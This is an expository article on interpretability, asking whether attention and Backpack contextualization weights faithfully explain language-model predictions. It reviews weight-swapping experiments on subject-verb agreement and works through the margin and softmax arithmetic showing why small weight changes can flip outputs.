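# Reading Attention Weights as Explanations: Why It Misleads and How to Guard Against It

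## What are attention-style weights, and what would make one an explanation?

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes as it processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. Each weight sets how much one position in the sequence draws on another, and the weights for any given position sum to 1. Most large language models depend on them. Because the weights form a word-by-word table that anyone can plot, they are easy to read as a record of what mattered. For example, if a model that sorts film reviews puts most of its weight on "dreadful", that seems to explain why it called the review negative. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights do explain a model's output, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

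The Backpack, a newer kind of language model, has weights that look much like attention weights, and its designers structured it to make its predictions easier to break down. We need to know how a model computes either kind of weight, and what it multiplies by that weight, to judge what the weight can explain.

### Attention in a Transformer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), transforms these vectors step by step, and ends with a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged,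 so the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, called the *margin*. When the margin changes sign, the other token becomes the more probable of the two.

Softmax also produces the attention weights, deeper inside the model. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tested it on machine translation. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To settle how much position *i* draws on position *j*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j* (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results), divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax across the positions. Vaswani and colleagues added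 the division because they suspected that large products would push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. A language model also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no position can draw on words that come after it. With $a_{ij}$ for the attention weight and $v_j$ for the value vector:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

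The result $r_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. Another learned matrix maps it back to the size of the model's main vectors, and the model adds it to the vector already at position *i*. A unit that does all this is called an attention head. Each layer has several parallel heads, each with its own matrices, and a feed-forward network that transforms every position separately and non-linearly. The model stacks these layers. The smallest GPT-2, a Transformer with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each position has 144 rows of attention weights.

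Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an attention head does two separable things. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from. The value and output matrices determine what information it takes and the form in which it passes that information on. Attention weights show only the first operation, so a plot of them shows only half of what the head does.

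Researchers have hoped to interpret transformers by reading their attention weights since the architecture was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples of heads whose patterns seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the appeal of attention weights to their explicit token-to-token map, which the recurrent networks of the time lacked.

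A second complication concerns the vectors that the weights multiply. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head in layer $l$ as

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j^{\,l-1}\,W_{OV}$$

where $W_{OV}$ joins the value and output matrices, and $x_j^{\,l-1}$ is the vector that the previous layer left at position *j*. In the first layer this vector holds the token's own embedding and some information about its place in the sequence. From the second layer on it also holds whatever earlier heads have brought there. By the tenth layer, the vector above the word "bank" may carry as much about "river" three words back as about "bank". A weight in a deep layer therefore falls on a position, and the word printed under that position in a plot is a label, possibly a poor one, for what the vector contains.

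### The Backpack model

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) built a model in which the weighted vectors do not depend on context. Their motivating example is a model that is biased towards "he" after "The CEO believes that". To correct this bias everywhere, one would like to change something about the word "CEO" once and be able to predict the effect in every sentence. In a Transformer, the effects of almost any such change vary with the surrounding words.

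A Backpack keeps *k* vectors, usually 16, for each word $x$ in its vocabulary, called *sense vectors* $C(x)_1,\dots,C(x)_k$. A feed-forward network computes them from the word alone, so after training one could store them in a lookup table. In shortened training runs of a mid-sized model, Hewitt and colleagues measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 38.6 with one sense per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. They acknowledge that the name "sense" is a little misleading, because these are not dictionary meanings. One sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another raises those of "replication" and "citation", and a third is associated with "settled". The senses specialise during ordinary training on next-word prediction, without labels.

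To predict what follows position *i*, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words in the context, each with its own weight, and applies one fixed matrix to the sum:

$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,\qquad \text{logits}_i=E^{\top}o_i$$

Here *j* runs over the positions up to *i*, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is the *contextualization weight* on sense $\ell$ of the word at position *j*. The logits are linear in $o_i$. Suppose one sense of "river" has a score of 3 for "water" and −1 for "loan". With a weight of 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the logit of "water" and subtracts 0.4 from the logit of "loan". With a weight of 0.2, both effects are halved, and this holds in any sentence. Sun and Hewitt (2023) explain in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that the word fixes the meaning of a sense, and the context determines only how important that meaning is.

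The weights come from a Transformer that processes the whole context. A final pair of query and key matrices for each sense then turns its output into the α's through a softmax. In Hewitt and colleagues' largest model, the part that computes the weights has 124 million of the 170 million parameters, and the complete model predicts text about as well as a plain Transformer with 124 million parameters.

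Softmax runs separately for each sense, so the weights of each sense sum to 1 over the positions. A weight of 0.3 on sense 5 of "the" means that this occurrence of "the" supplies 30 per cent of the sense-5 mixture. It cannot be compared with the weight on sense 6 of the same word, because the two weights belong to different sums. With 16 senses and a context of ten tokens, a single prediction uses 160 weights that sum to 16. The model cannot use these weights to turn a sense off altogether, because it can only shift that sense's weight from one position to another.

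The formula resembles attention because, as Hewitt and colleagues show, a single layer of self-attention applied to vectors that do not yet depend on context is itself a Backpack, with the transformed embeddings as sense vectors. A deep Transformer differs because it applies its weights to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, then sends the result through more non-linear layers. In a Backpack, context affects the output only through α. This makes the sense vectors easy to inspect, but how the weights arise is as hard to follow as anything in an ordinary Transformer, because an ordinary Transformer produces them.

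For both kinds of model, a *raw weight* is the weight as the model computes it, before the model multiplies anything by it. A *weight profile* is the pattern of raw weights over all positions (and, in a Backpack, all senses), either for one input or averaged over many.

### Routing, contribution and cause

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a head at the last position puts a weight of 0.6 on the position of "keys". A reader who sees this weight in a plot may draw three conclusions at once. The first, about routing, is that the head took 60 per cent of its mixture from that position. The second, about contribution, is that what came from there raised the score of "are" by a large amount. The third and boldest, about cause, is that the model wrote "are" because of "keys".

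The claim about routing is true by construction, since it restates what the head computed. In a deep layer it has the weakness already described, because the position of "keys" and the word "keys" are different things. The claim also doesn't establish whether the head moved any significant information from that position.

A *contribution* is the weight multiplied by the vector it weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) rewrites attention as a sum of such products to make the second factor visible, and *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that the result of any sum of vectors depends on their directions as well as their sizes, because opposed vectors cancel. In a Backpack, one can follow a contribution all the way to the logits. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Backpack Language Models* that in this architecture "a weight is a contribution". This is shorthand,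 because the contribution also depends on the sense's scores, although these are fixed and open to inspection. In a deep Transformer, the product is what was added to the head's own output. Ferrando and colleagues show how to compute the direct effect of that output on the logits, but later layers also transform the output, and the calculation leaves out those indirect effects.

Causal claims are about what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether the model would still have written "is" if "keys" had been "key", or if the head had put its weight elsewhere. Looking at one run cannot answer that. Kadem and Zheng distinguish the hypotheses and correlations that patterns in the weights can supply from causal claims, which require changing something inside the model and recording the effect.

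A Backpack's contributions are exact, but a word's contribution can still differ from its causal effect on the prediction. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, Chen and Kim computed the contribution of every sense of every context word in the 170-million-parameter model, and they warn that these scores do not capture how far a word is "responsible" for a prediction. A word's own senses enter the sum, but the word also enters the Transformer that sets the weights on the senses of all the other words. It can therefore add almost nothing to the sum and still decide the output through those weights.

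Weight and causal effect can also differ widely in practice. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports on a related design in which each part of the network takes a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. One source carried less than half the average weight of the largest source, yet removing it did five times as much damage to the prediction. These weights connect layers rather than words, so the figure does not transfer to ordinary attention, but the computation has the same form.

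### Faithful and plausible explanations

A weight profile offered as an explanation can be judged on two largely independent criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their invented example, a system that is supposed to mark the important words in a text instead marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust answers that come with marked punctuation, yet the marks would not reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement of explanations nor the performance of people who use them can test faithfulness. An explanation that is plausible but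 unfaithful may be the worst outcome. For instance, a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending could mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Attention weights are exposed to this danger because they often look sensible. A head that links a verb to its object matches what a linguist would expect, but the match is evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models that people call "inherently interpretable", a label they treat as a claim that needs checking. Hewitt and colleagues write that no architecture is inherently interpretable, and that their own, the Backpack, provides tools whose value depends on the purpose.

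Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on a few unspoken assumptions, two of which matter for weights. The first is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, weights would fail as an explanation if they hardly moved while the prediction flipped, or if they changed beyond recognition while the prediction stayed the same. This standard is severe when two outputs are nearly tied, because a small but real difference in the computation can then change the prediction.

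The second assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of one another. In their analysis, a map of importance over the input can be faithful only if this assumption holds. A Backpack partly satisfies it. Its contributions add up exactly, but each weight depends on the entire context, so changing one word may change the contribution of every other word.

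They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to establish how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs. For weights, the degree also depends on the claim being made, since the same set of weights can describe routing exactly, contribution roughly and cause poorly.

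### The caution of 2023

Chen and Kim warn about this kind of reading in a footnote, where they caution that raw contextualization weights may be hard to interpret. "Even small variations may have an impact on model predictions", they write, adding that how this happens may not be immediately obvious. The footnote accompanies a result on groups of similar sentences whose weights varied little.

Sarah Chen and Tae Kyu Kim wrote the study in 2023 as a project for CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing with deep learning, and it was not peer reviewed. Their mentor was John Hewitt, the first author of the Backpack paper, so the warning comes from people who knew the model well. The warning is tentative, with a "may" in each of its two sentences, and the footnote doesn't include a mechanism or a measurement of how small a variation can be and still matter.

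Reading attention weights as explanations raises two questions. The first is how far anyone can interpret raw weights, and whether doing so supports any claim beyond how the model routes information. The second is how small changes in the weights affect a prediction, and how someone who sees only the weights could tell a harmless change from one that flips the output.

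## Can nearly identical weight profiles go with different predictions?

Nearly identical weight profiles can go with different predictions, at least in one Backpack model and one kind of sentence. In the experiment behind their warning, Chen and Kim tested whether similar sentences produce similar contextualization weights, and how those weights affect the form of a verb. They used the 170-million-parameter Backpack with 16 senses per word. Verb agreement suits this test because changing one word, "author" to "authors", changes the correct verb from "smiles" to "smile".

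Chen and Kim took their sentences from a test set introduced in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which has about 350,000 pairs of English sentences generated from templates and short word lists. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Chen and Kim also paired each grammatical singular sentence with its grammatical plural counterpart. They kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token, so that the model's choice depends on just two logits, and they left out "is" and "are" as special cases.

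### Two averaged profiles

For the first part of the experiment, Chen and Kim used sentences of the form "the [subject] [verb] and [verb]", such as "the author laughs and smiles". They recorded the weights the model used to predict the second verb. Each sentence has 64 weights, one for each of the 16 senses of the four context words. They averaged these weights separately over the singular and plural sentences and plotted both averages with their standard deviations.

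The standard deviations were low, so sentences with the same structure had much the same profile whichever noun and verb they contained. The singular and plural averages were also similar, differing mostly in sense 5 of "the". Part of the shared shape has little to do with agreement. For example, the model often puts a high weight on sense 3 of the word just before the prediction, here "and", and that sense tends to promote common continuations.

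Sense 5 of "the" affects agreement. The plural verb forms "were", "concede", "admit" and "remain" are among the words whose scores it lowers most. Giving it more weight lowers a plural verb's score relative to that of its singular form. For each sense, the weights sum to 1 across the four words, so any change in the weight on sense 5 of "the" forces an opposite change in the total weight on sense 5 of the other three. That opposite change is harder to see in a plot because it is spread over three words.

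The two plots therefore look almost the same, although the model predicts "smiles" in one case and "smile" in the other. The different predictions could come from the words rather than the small difference in weights, because "authors" has different sense vectors from "author", and those vectors might favour a plural verb under either set of weights. To separate the two influences, we have to change the weights while keeping the words the same.

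### Swapping the weights

Chen and Kim did this by transferring weights within each singular/plural pair. For example, they replaced the model's weights for "the author laughs and" with the weights it computes for "the authors laugh and". The model then added up the sense vectors of the singular words using the plural sentence's weights. If "smile" now scored higher than "smiles", the transfer had flipped the prediction. They also transferred weights from the singular sentence to the plural one, and counted a flip only where the model had originally chosen the right form.

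Chen and Kim repeated the transfer in several constructions, including simple agreement ("the author laughs") and the verb coordination described above. In reflexive sentences ("the author injured himself"), the model chooses between "himself" and "themselves". In sentential complements ("the mechanics said the author laughs"), another noun comes before the subject "author". They split the sentential complements into two groups, apparently by whether that noun is plural or singular.

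| Construction | Singular weights in a plural sentence | Plural weights in a singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Verb coordination | 13 of 20 (65%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Reflexives | 1 of 140 (0.7%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| Sentential complement, plural first noun | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| Sentential complement, singular first noun | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 11 of 120 (9%) |

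The coordination sentences provide the strongest evidence. In "the author laughs and", both the noun and the first verb are singular. Substituting plural weights and changing nothing else made the plural verb more probable in all 20 sentences, so the difference between the two sets of weights was enough to reverse the prediction.

This is possible because the subject also influences the weights on the other words. The sense vectors of "the" are the same in both sentences, but the model can convey whether the subject is singular or plural by changing the weight on a sense of "the" that makes plural verbs less likely. Chen and Kim conclude that the subject's sense vectors may not be the main influence on the verb, and that the weights shift this role to nearby function words. When they rescaled sense 5 of "the" by hand, the verb changed in the direction this account predicts.

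Part of the reason the model wrote "smile" is a modest difference in the weight on "the". Someone reading the weight profile will look for a high weight on "authors" instead, and nobody could recognise the difference on "the" without knowing both what the sense does and what its weight would have been in the singular sentence.

Outside coordination, however, the prediction usually followed the words rather than the weights. Plural weights flipped the prediction in 52 of the other 400 singular sentences, and singular weights flipped it in 6 of the other 400 plural ones. One possible reason is the position of the subject. Chen and Kim note that the model gives disproportionate weight to the immediately preceding word. In simple agreement and sentential complements, that word is the subject, whose senses can favour the right verb. In coordination it is "and", which has no number. The reflexives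 don't fit this explanation well, because the word before the pronoun is a past-tense verb, which also has no number, yet flips were still rare. Chen and Kim did not test why the constructions differ.

### Why did plural weights flip more sentences?

Across all five groups, plural weights flipped the prediction for 72 of 420 singular sentences, while singular weights flipped it for only 19 of 420 plural ones. Chen and Kim take the lower number as a sign that the subject still carries significant information about the verb. To find out how, they suggest replacing a plural subject's sense vectors with those of its singular form, one at a time.

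In a footnote, they also suggest that a general bias towards plural verbs might account for part of the asymmetry, since the unmodified model did better on plural sentences than on singular ones. Suppose the correct verb leads by 3 logits in a typical plural sentence and by 1 in a typical singular sentence. If transferring the weights reduced the lead by 2 in both, the prediction would flip for the singular sentence but not for the plural one, even though the weights had exactly the same influence on each.

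In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) report such a bias in a related model, GPT-2. They compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect verbs, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In every structure, the correct verb had a larger advantage after plural subjects than after singular ones, whether any other noun in the sentence was singular or plural. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may treat the plural form as a default, because English marks only the third person singular in the present tense. But the direction of the bias depends on the model. An older recurrent network that Marvin and Linzen tested often preferred singular verbs in sentences such as "The authors that the ministers like laugh", where both nouns are plural. Researchers would therefore have to measure the bias in the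 Backpack itself, for each construction.

A plural bias can't explain the whole table. All 20 singular coordination sentences flipped, and a flip counts only if the original prediction was correct, so the model must have first predicted the singular verb in all 20. A plural bias could at most have narrowed the singular verb's lead in those sentences. Also, 13 of the 20 plural coordination sentences flipped to the singular, which is the opposite of what a plural bias would favor.

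The experiment lacks a useful control: swapping weights between sentences of the same grammatical number. Weights from any other sentence might disrupt the model, which might then default to plural verbs. If so, putting the weights of "the pilot laughs and" into "the author laughs and" would also produce plural verbs. The low spread within each group makes this unlikely, since the two singular sentences should have very similar weights. But Chen and Kim themselves warn that similar weights don't guarantee similar predictions.

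### How small was the difference?

The transfer replaced all the weights at once, so it doesn't show which ones caused the flips. The averaged profiles differ mainly in sense 5 of "the", but many smaller differences could have added up to cause them. A narrower test would copy the weights from the partner sentence one sense at a time, starting with sense 5. Each sense's weights would be copied for all the words together so that they still sum to 1.

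Chen and Kim judged the similarity of the profiles from plots of averages. They did not report how far apart the two sets of weights in a pair were or how far each transfer moved the margin. These figures matter because weights can change by very different amounts between two contexts. Skianis and colleagues trained a different Backpack with ordinary non-negative weights, and compared the weights on the word "bank" in a river context and in a financial context. The weight on a sense related to finance rose from 0.09 to 0.36, while the weight on a sense related to rivers fell from 0.07 to 0.06. People might call the second change small, but hardly the first. Chen and Kim's transfer shows that the differences between paired profiles can matter, but does not establish how small a difference can be and still flip a prediction.

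Counting flips also discards information. A transfer that cut the margin from 3 to 0.1 would count as a failure, so the low counts for reflexives don't prove that the weights carried no number there. A graded measure exists in later work on agreement. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, divide the change in margin that an intervention produces by the whole difference in margin between the two original sentences:

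$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Here *m* is always the margin between the same two verb forms. The donor sentence supplies the internal values, and the recipient sentence receives them. A result of 0 means the intervention left the margin unchanged, and 1 means it moved the margin to the donor's value. Applied to the weight transfer, this measure would show how much of the singular/plural difference passes through the weights in each construction, and it would be less sensitive to a plural bias than a count of flips.

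The samples are also small, and Chen and Kim give no confidence intervals. For 13 flips out of 20, a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's method) is about 43 to 82 per cent. For simple agreement, the intervals are 1 to 24 per cent for 1 out of 20 and 18 to 57 per cent for 7 out of 20, so they overlap. These intervals are probably too narrow, since they assume the sentences are independent.

The sentences almost certainly share most of their words. Marvin and Linzen's lists contain ten human subjects, and the group sizes in the table match what the lists would produce if two ordinary verbs passed the single-token filter. Ten subjects and two verbs make 20 simple sentences, and combining these with two introductory nouns and three verbs of saying or thinking makes 120. Ten subjects, seven reflexive verbs and two singular pronouns make 140. With so few verbs, the result might depend on which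 ones were used. In Marvin and Linzen's tests of simple agreement, their recurrent network's accuracy ranged from 60 per cent for "swims" to 100 per cent for "is" and "are".

This reconstruction also suggests that the denominators include every pair, even those the model got wrong before the transfer, which couldn't count as flips. If so, the flip rate among sentences that could flip is higher than the rate in the table, especially for singular sentences, where the model made more mistakes.

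No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a second Backpack. Skianis and colleagues summarise later work, which has extended the architecture to Chinese characters, edited models through their senses, adapted senses to other languages and reduced gender bias in document retrieval. They also re-ran a set of tests on the publicly released Backpack and reproduced its published word-similarity results, but they report no test of agreement or weight transfer.

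### Similar swaps in Transformers

Researchers have made comparable swaps in ordinary Transformers, but those swaps have to be interpreted differently. A word's sense vectors in a Backpack are the same in every sentence, while a Transformer's value vectors can already contain information from other words, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Swapping the attention weights doesn't remove that information.

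Finlayson and colleagues came closest to Chen and Kim's question. They took the smallest standard GPT-2 and set one attention head at a time to the state it takes when a singular subject is made plural, or a plural one singular, then measured the effect on the verb. In most sentence structures, positive and negative effects were about equally common, and their sum over all heads was usually near zero, so the researchers suspect the effects were largely noise. These results don't conflict with Chen and Kim's, because Chen and Kim replaced all the weights together. If many heads each contribute a little, changing only one could easily miss the effect.

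Gidi and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement on a much larger scale, in 29 languages and six models. They replaced the whole output of individual heads and found that a model uses similar sets of heads for languages with verb inflection. A head's output combines its weights with its value vectors, so we can't tell from this study whether the weights or the value vectors carried the subject's number.

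Two other studies from 2026 separated the effect of the attention weights from that of the value vectors, on tasks unrelated to grammar, and reached very different figures. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. In one head of Llama-3, they replaced only the attention weights with those from a run without the passage, and kept the value vectors. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42.10 per cent on average, about nine-tenths of the 47.28 per cent increase from replacing the head's entire output.

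Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, found the opposite balance. They gave models a written procedure, such as a rule for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that either agreed with it or included conflicting details, such as a recipe with eggs. They copied internal values from the run with the agreeing text into the run with the conflicting one and measured how far the margin moved back towards a valid answer. The table shows the effect of copying only the weights or only the value vectors over the whole prompt, as a share of the effect of copying both.

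| Model | Attention weights only | Value vectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.5% | 82.6% |

The shares don't add up to 100 per cent, presumably because some of the effect requires both changes together. When Jiang and colleagues restricted the swap to the retrieved text, the weights accounted for more of the effect, 25.7 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 17.7 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, but still much less than the value vectors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) similarly found that replacing a model's whole internal state at a position while holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90 per cent of the effect.

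The design of the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In the persuasion experiment, both prompts list the same four options, and Sun and colleagues selected a head that copies whichever option its weights favour, so moving the weight from one option to another is almost enough to change the answer. In the experiment with procedures, the retrieved texts differ, so the information each position can pass on differs too. The coordination sentences are like the persuasion task because "the" supplies the same sense vectors in both versions and only their weights can change. But the persuasion experiment's shift in attention would be obvious in a plot of the weights, so the experiment does not show whether a barely visible difference could also change a Transformer's answer.

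## Why can a small change in the weights change the prediction?

A small change in the weights can change a prediction because the model multiplies each weight by a value vector, which can be large and doesn't appear in a plot of the weights. The arithmetic is simplest for a single head whose output goes to the logits through one linear map.

### How a change in weights moves the margin

Take two candidate words, "smiles" and "smile". Let $g_j$ be the margin that "smiles" gains over "smile" for each unit of weight on position *j*. To find it, apply the linear map to the vector at position *j* and subtract the score for "smile" from the score for "smiles". With $\alpha_j$ for the weights, the margin *m* and its response to a change in the weights are

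$$m=\sum_j \alpha_j g_j,\qquad \Delta m=\sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\, g_j$$

The second formula assumes that the vectors, and so the $g_j$, stay the same. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) similarly states that, in Transformers, the weight on a position and the alignment of its value vector with the output together determine what that position adds to a logit.

Because the weights sum to 1, the changes $\Delta\alpha_j$ sum to 0. Subtracting the same number from every $g_j$ therefore leaves $\Delta m$ as it was. If that number lies halfway between the largest and the smallest *g*, every remaining value is at most half the range, and so

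$$|\Delta m|\le \tfrac12\sum_j|\Delta\alpha_j|\,(g_{\max}-g_{\min})$$

Half the total absolute change is the amount of weight that moved, since the sum counts each move twice, where the weight leaves and where it arrives. The margin shifts by the full bound when all of that weight goes from the position with the largest *g* to the one with the smallest, or the other way round. It doesn't shift when the weight moves between positions with equal *g*. The bound also implies that the preference cannot flip if less weight moves than $|m|/(g_{\max}-g_{\min})$.

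In a Backpack these formulas are exact, because its logits are linear in the weights. In the model code on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share trained models, the linear map has no bias term. Chen and Kim use the same product to score how much a sense favours one word over another, multiplying the sense's weight by the difference between its scores for the two words.

A Backpack has many senses, and as Hewitt and colleagues specify, the weights sum to 1 separately for each. The bound therefore applies to each sense, and the bounds add up:

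$$|\Delta m|\le\sum_{\ell} T_\ell R_\ell$$

Here $T_\ell$ is the amount of weight that moves within sense $\ell$, and $R_\ell$ is the range of *g* across the positions for that sense. Suppose that 0.01 of the weight moves within each of 16 senses, across a range of 3. Each sense then shifts the margin by 0.03. If all 16 shifts have the same sign, they total 0.48, although no weight has changed by more than 0.01. If their signs were random and independent, a typical total would be about 0.12. But one Transformer computes all the weights, so there is little reason to expect independence.

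### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model with a single sense per word has read "the author laughs and" and must choose between "smiles" and "smile". A positive margin means "smiles" scores higher.

| Word | *g* | Original weight | 0.02 moved from "the" to "and" | 0.20 moved from "author" to "laughs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| author | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
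| laughs | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| and | −3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| **Margin** | | **+0.18** | **−0.48** | **+0.18** |

Moving 0.02 of the weight from "the" to "and" lowers the margin by 0.60 at "the" and another 0.06 at "and". This total drop of 0.66 changes the prediction to "smile". Moving ten times as much weight from "author" to "laughs" leaves the margin unchanged, because the two words have the same *g*. The smallest move that could change the predicted verb is the original margin of 0.18 divided by 33, the range of *g*, or about 0.0055.

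We chose the 30 and the 0.18 deliberately, because a small move flips the verb only if *g* has a wide range, the margin is small, or both. Had the margin been 5, the same move of 0.02 would have left "smiles" ahead by 4.34. The flip is also a modest change in probability. Considering only the two verbs, they were almost equally likely before the move, and "smiles" falls from 54 to 38 per cent.

### Why the eye misses it

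On a bar chart where a weight of 1 is ten centimetres tall, the move that flips the verb changes two bars by two millimetres each, while the move that has no effect changes two bars by two centimetres each. Anyone comparing the charts would pick the wrong move as the one that flips the verb, because the charts show the weights but not *g*. Chen and Kim's plot of averaged weights has the same problem, since it leaves out the logits that the weights scale.

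Averaging the weights across sentences hides more of these changes. Suppose the weight on "the" rises by 0.02 in one sentence and falls by 0.02 in another, with "and" taking up the difference. The average profile stays the same, while one margin rises by 0.66 and the other falls by 0.66. In the invented example, 0.02 is more than three times the change needed to change the predicted verb, yet a standard deviation of that size would look like a short error bar, and a reader might take it as proof that the profile is stable.

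Multiplying an average weight by an average *g* can give the wrong average contribution. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.02 and a *g* of 10 in one sentence, and a weight of 0.10 and a *g* of 50 in another because the verb is different. Multiplying the averages gives 0.06 × 30 = 1.8, but the average contribution is 2.6, because the higher weight occurs with the higher *g*. The weight and *g* have to be multiplied within each sentence before averaging.

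The plot also omits the margin, so readers can't tell from the weights alone whether a change is large enough to alter the prediction. This explanation supplies the mechanism missing from Chen and Kim's footnote. It also fits their verb flips, in which the weight on a sense of "the" with a strong effect on verb number differed modestly between singular and plural sentences. Confirming it for their sentences would require computing *g* and the margin for each pair, which is straightforward with a Backpack.

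### When do small changes in the scores move the weights?

The weights come out of a softmax, so a change in the input reaches them through the scores $s_j$, the scaled products of queries and keys. Since $\log\alpha_j$ equals $s_j$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, differentiating gives

$$d\alpha_j=\alpha_j\Big(ds_j-\sum_i\alpha_i\,ds_i\Big)$$

A weight rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the score changes, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If only one score changes, its weight changes at a rate of $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half. Raising the score by 0.1 then raises the weight by about 0.025. At a weight of 0.99 or 0.01, the same increase in the score raises the weight by only about 0.001.

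Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, worked out how strongly the whole set of weights can respond. They write the derivative as the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)-\alpha\alpha^{\top}$, and show that it can stretch a small change in the scores by a factor of at most

$$\alpha_{(1)}\,(1-\alpha_{(1)}+\alpha_{(2)})$$

where $\alpha_{(1)}$ and $\alpha_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. The factor peaks at one half, when two positions share all the weight equally. It approaches zero when one position has nearly all the weight, and also when the weight is spread evenly over very many positions. On attention maps from a large image model, this limit exceeded the true value by only 3.5 per cent on average. A head that is torn between two positions is therefore the most sensitive to small changes in its scores.

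Whether the prediction is sensitive also depends on *g*. Combining the derivative with the margin formula gives

$$dm=\sum_j\alpha_j\,(g_j-m)\,ds_j$$

A score matters to the margin when its position has both a substantial weight and a *g* far from the current margin. In the invented example, the margin changes per unit of score at a rate of about 1.79 for "the", 0.40 for "author", 0.04 for "laughs" and −2.23 for "and". Lowering the score of "the" by just over 0.1 flips the verb. This cuts its weight from 0.06 to 0.054, and softmax distributes the difference over the other three words.

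### What changes in a deep Transformer

In a deep Transformer, a head's output passes through further layers before it reaches the logits, so no fixed $g_j$ exists. We can instead define $g_j$ as the slope of the margin with respect to the weight on position *j*, with all the later layers recomputed. The formula for $\Delta m$ then holds only to first order. It is accurate for very small changes in the weights and less reliable for larger ones, because the slopes change as the weights do.

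Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs zero for any negative input and passes on any positive input unchanged. At an input of −0.05 its slope is zero, so the first-order formula gives no effect through this unit. But a shift of 0.1 raises the input to 0.05, and the unit then outputs 0.05. The bound on the margin fails for the same reason, unless it uses the widest range of slopes found anywhere between the old weights and the new ones.

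Normalization adds another complication. Transformers rescale the vector at each position, usually before every attention and feed-forward step. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give the formula for a common version, RMSNorm, in which *d* is the number of entries in the vector *x* and γ holds a learned factor for each entry:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{|x|}\sqrt d$$

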